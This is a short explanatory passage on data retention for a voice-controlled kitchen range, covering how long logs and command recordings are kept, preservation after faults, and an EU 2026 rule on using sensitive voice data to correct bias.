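The range could reasonably keep different data for different lengths of time. For example, it could store versions, decisions and relay states for five years, since these reveal relatively little, though they still show when someone was cooking. It could keep recordings of commands on the appliance for 48 hours and then overwrite them. If the over-temperature cut-out trips, or an element draws current after "off", the range would preserve the recordings from the previous ten minutes and notify the household. The drawback is that recordings are lost if nobody notices the harm for several days.

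The European Union's 2026 amendment lets developers use sensitive data, such as recordings that reveal a speech disorder, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, such as unequal error rates, that could affect safety. They must first show that artificial or anonymous data wouldn't work. A developer might cite the earlier tests with children's voices, in which artificial voices hid most of the errors. The rule also bars other parties from accessing the data, so a range manufacturer couldn't use it to justify sending such recordings to an outside speech service for testing.
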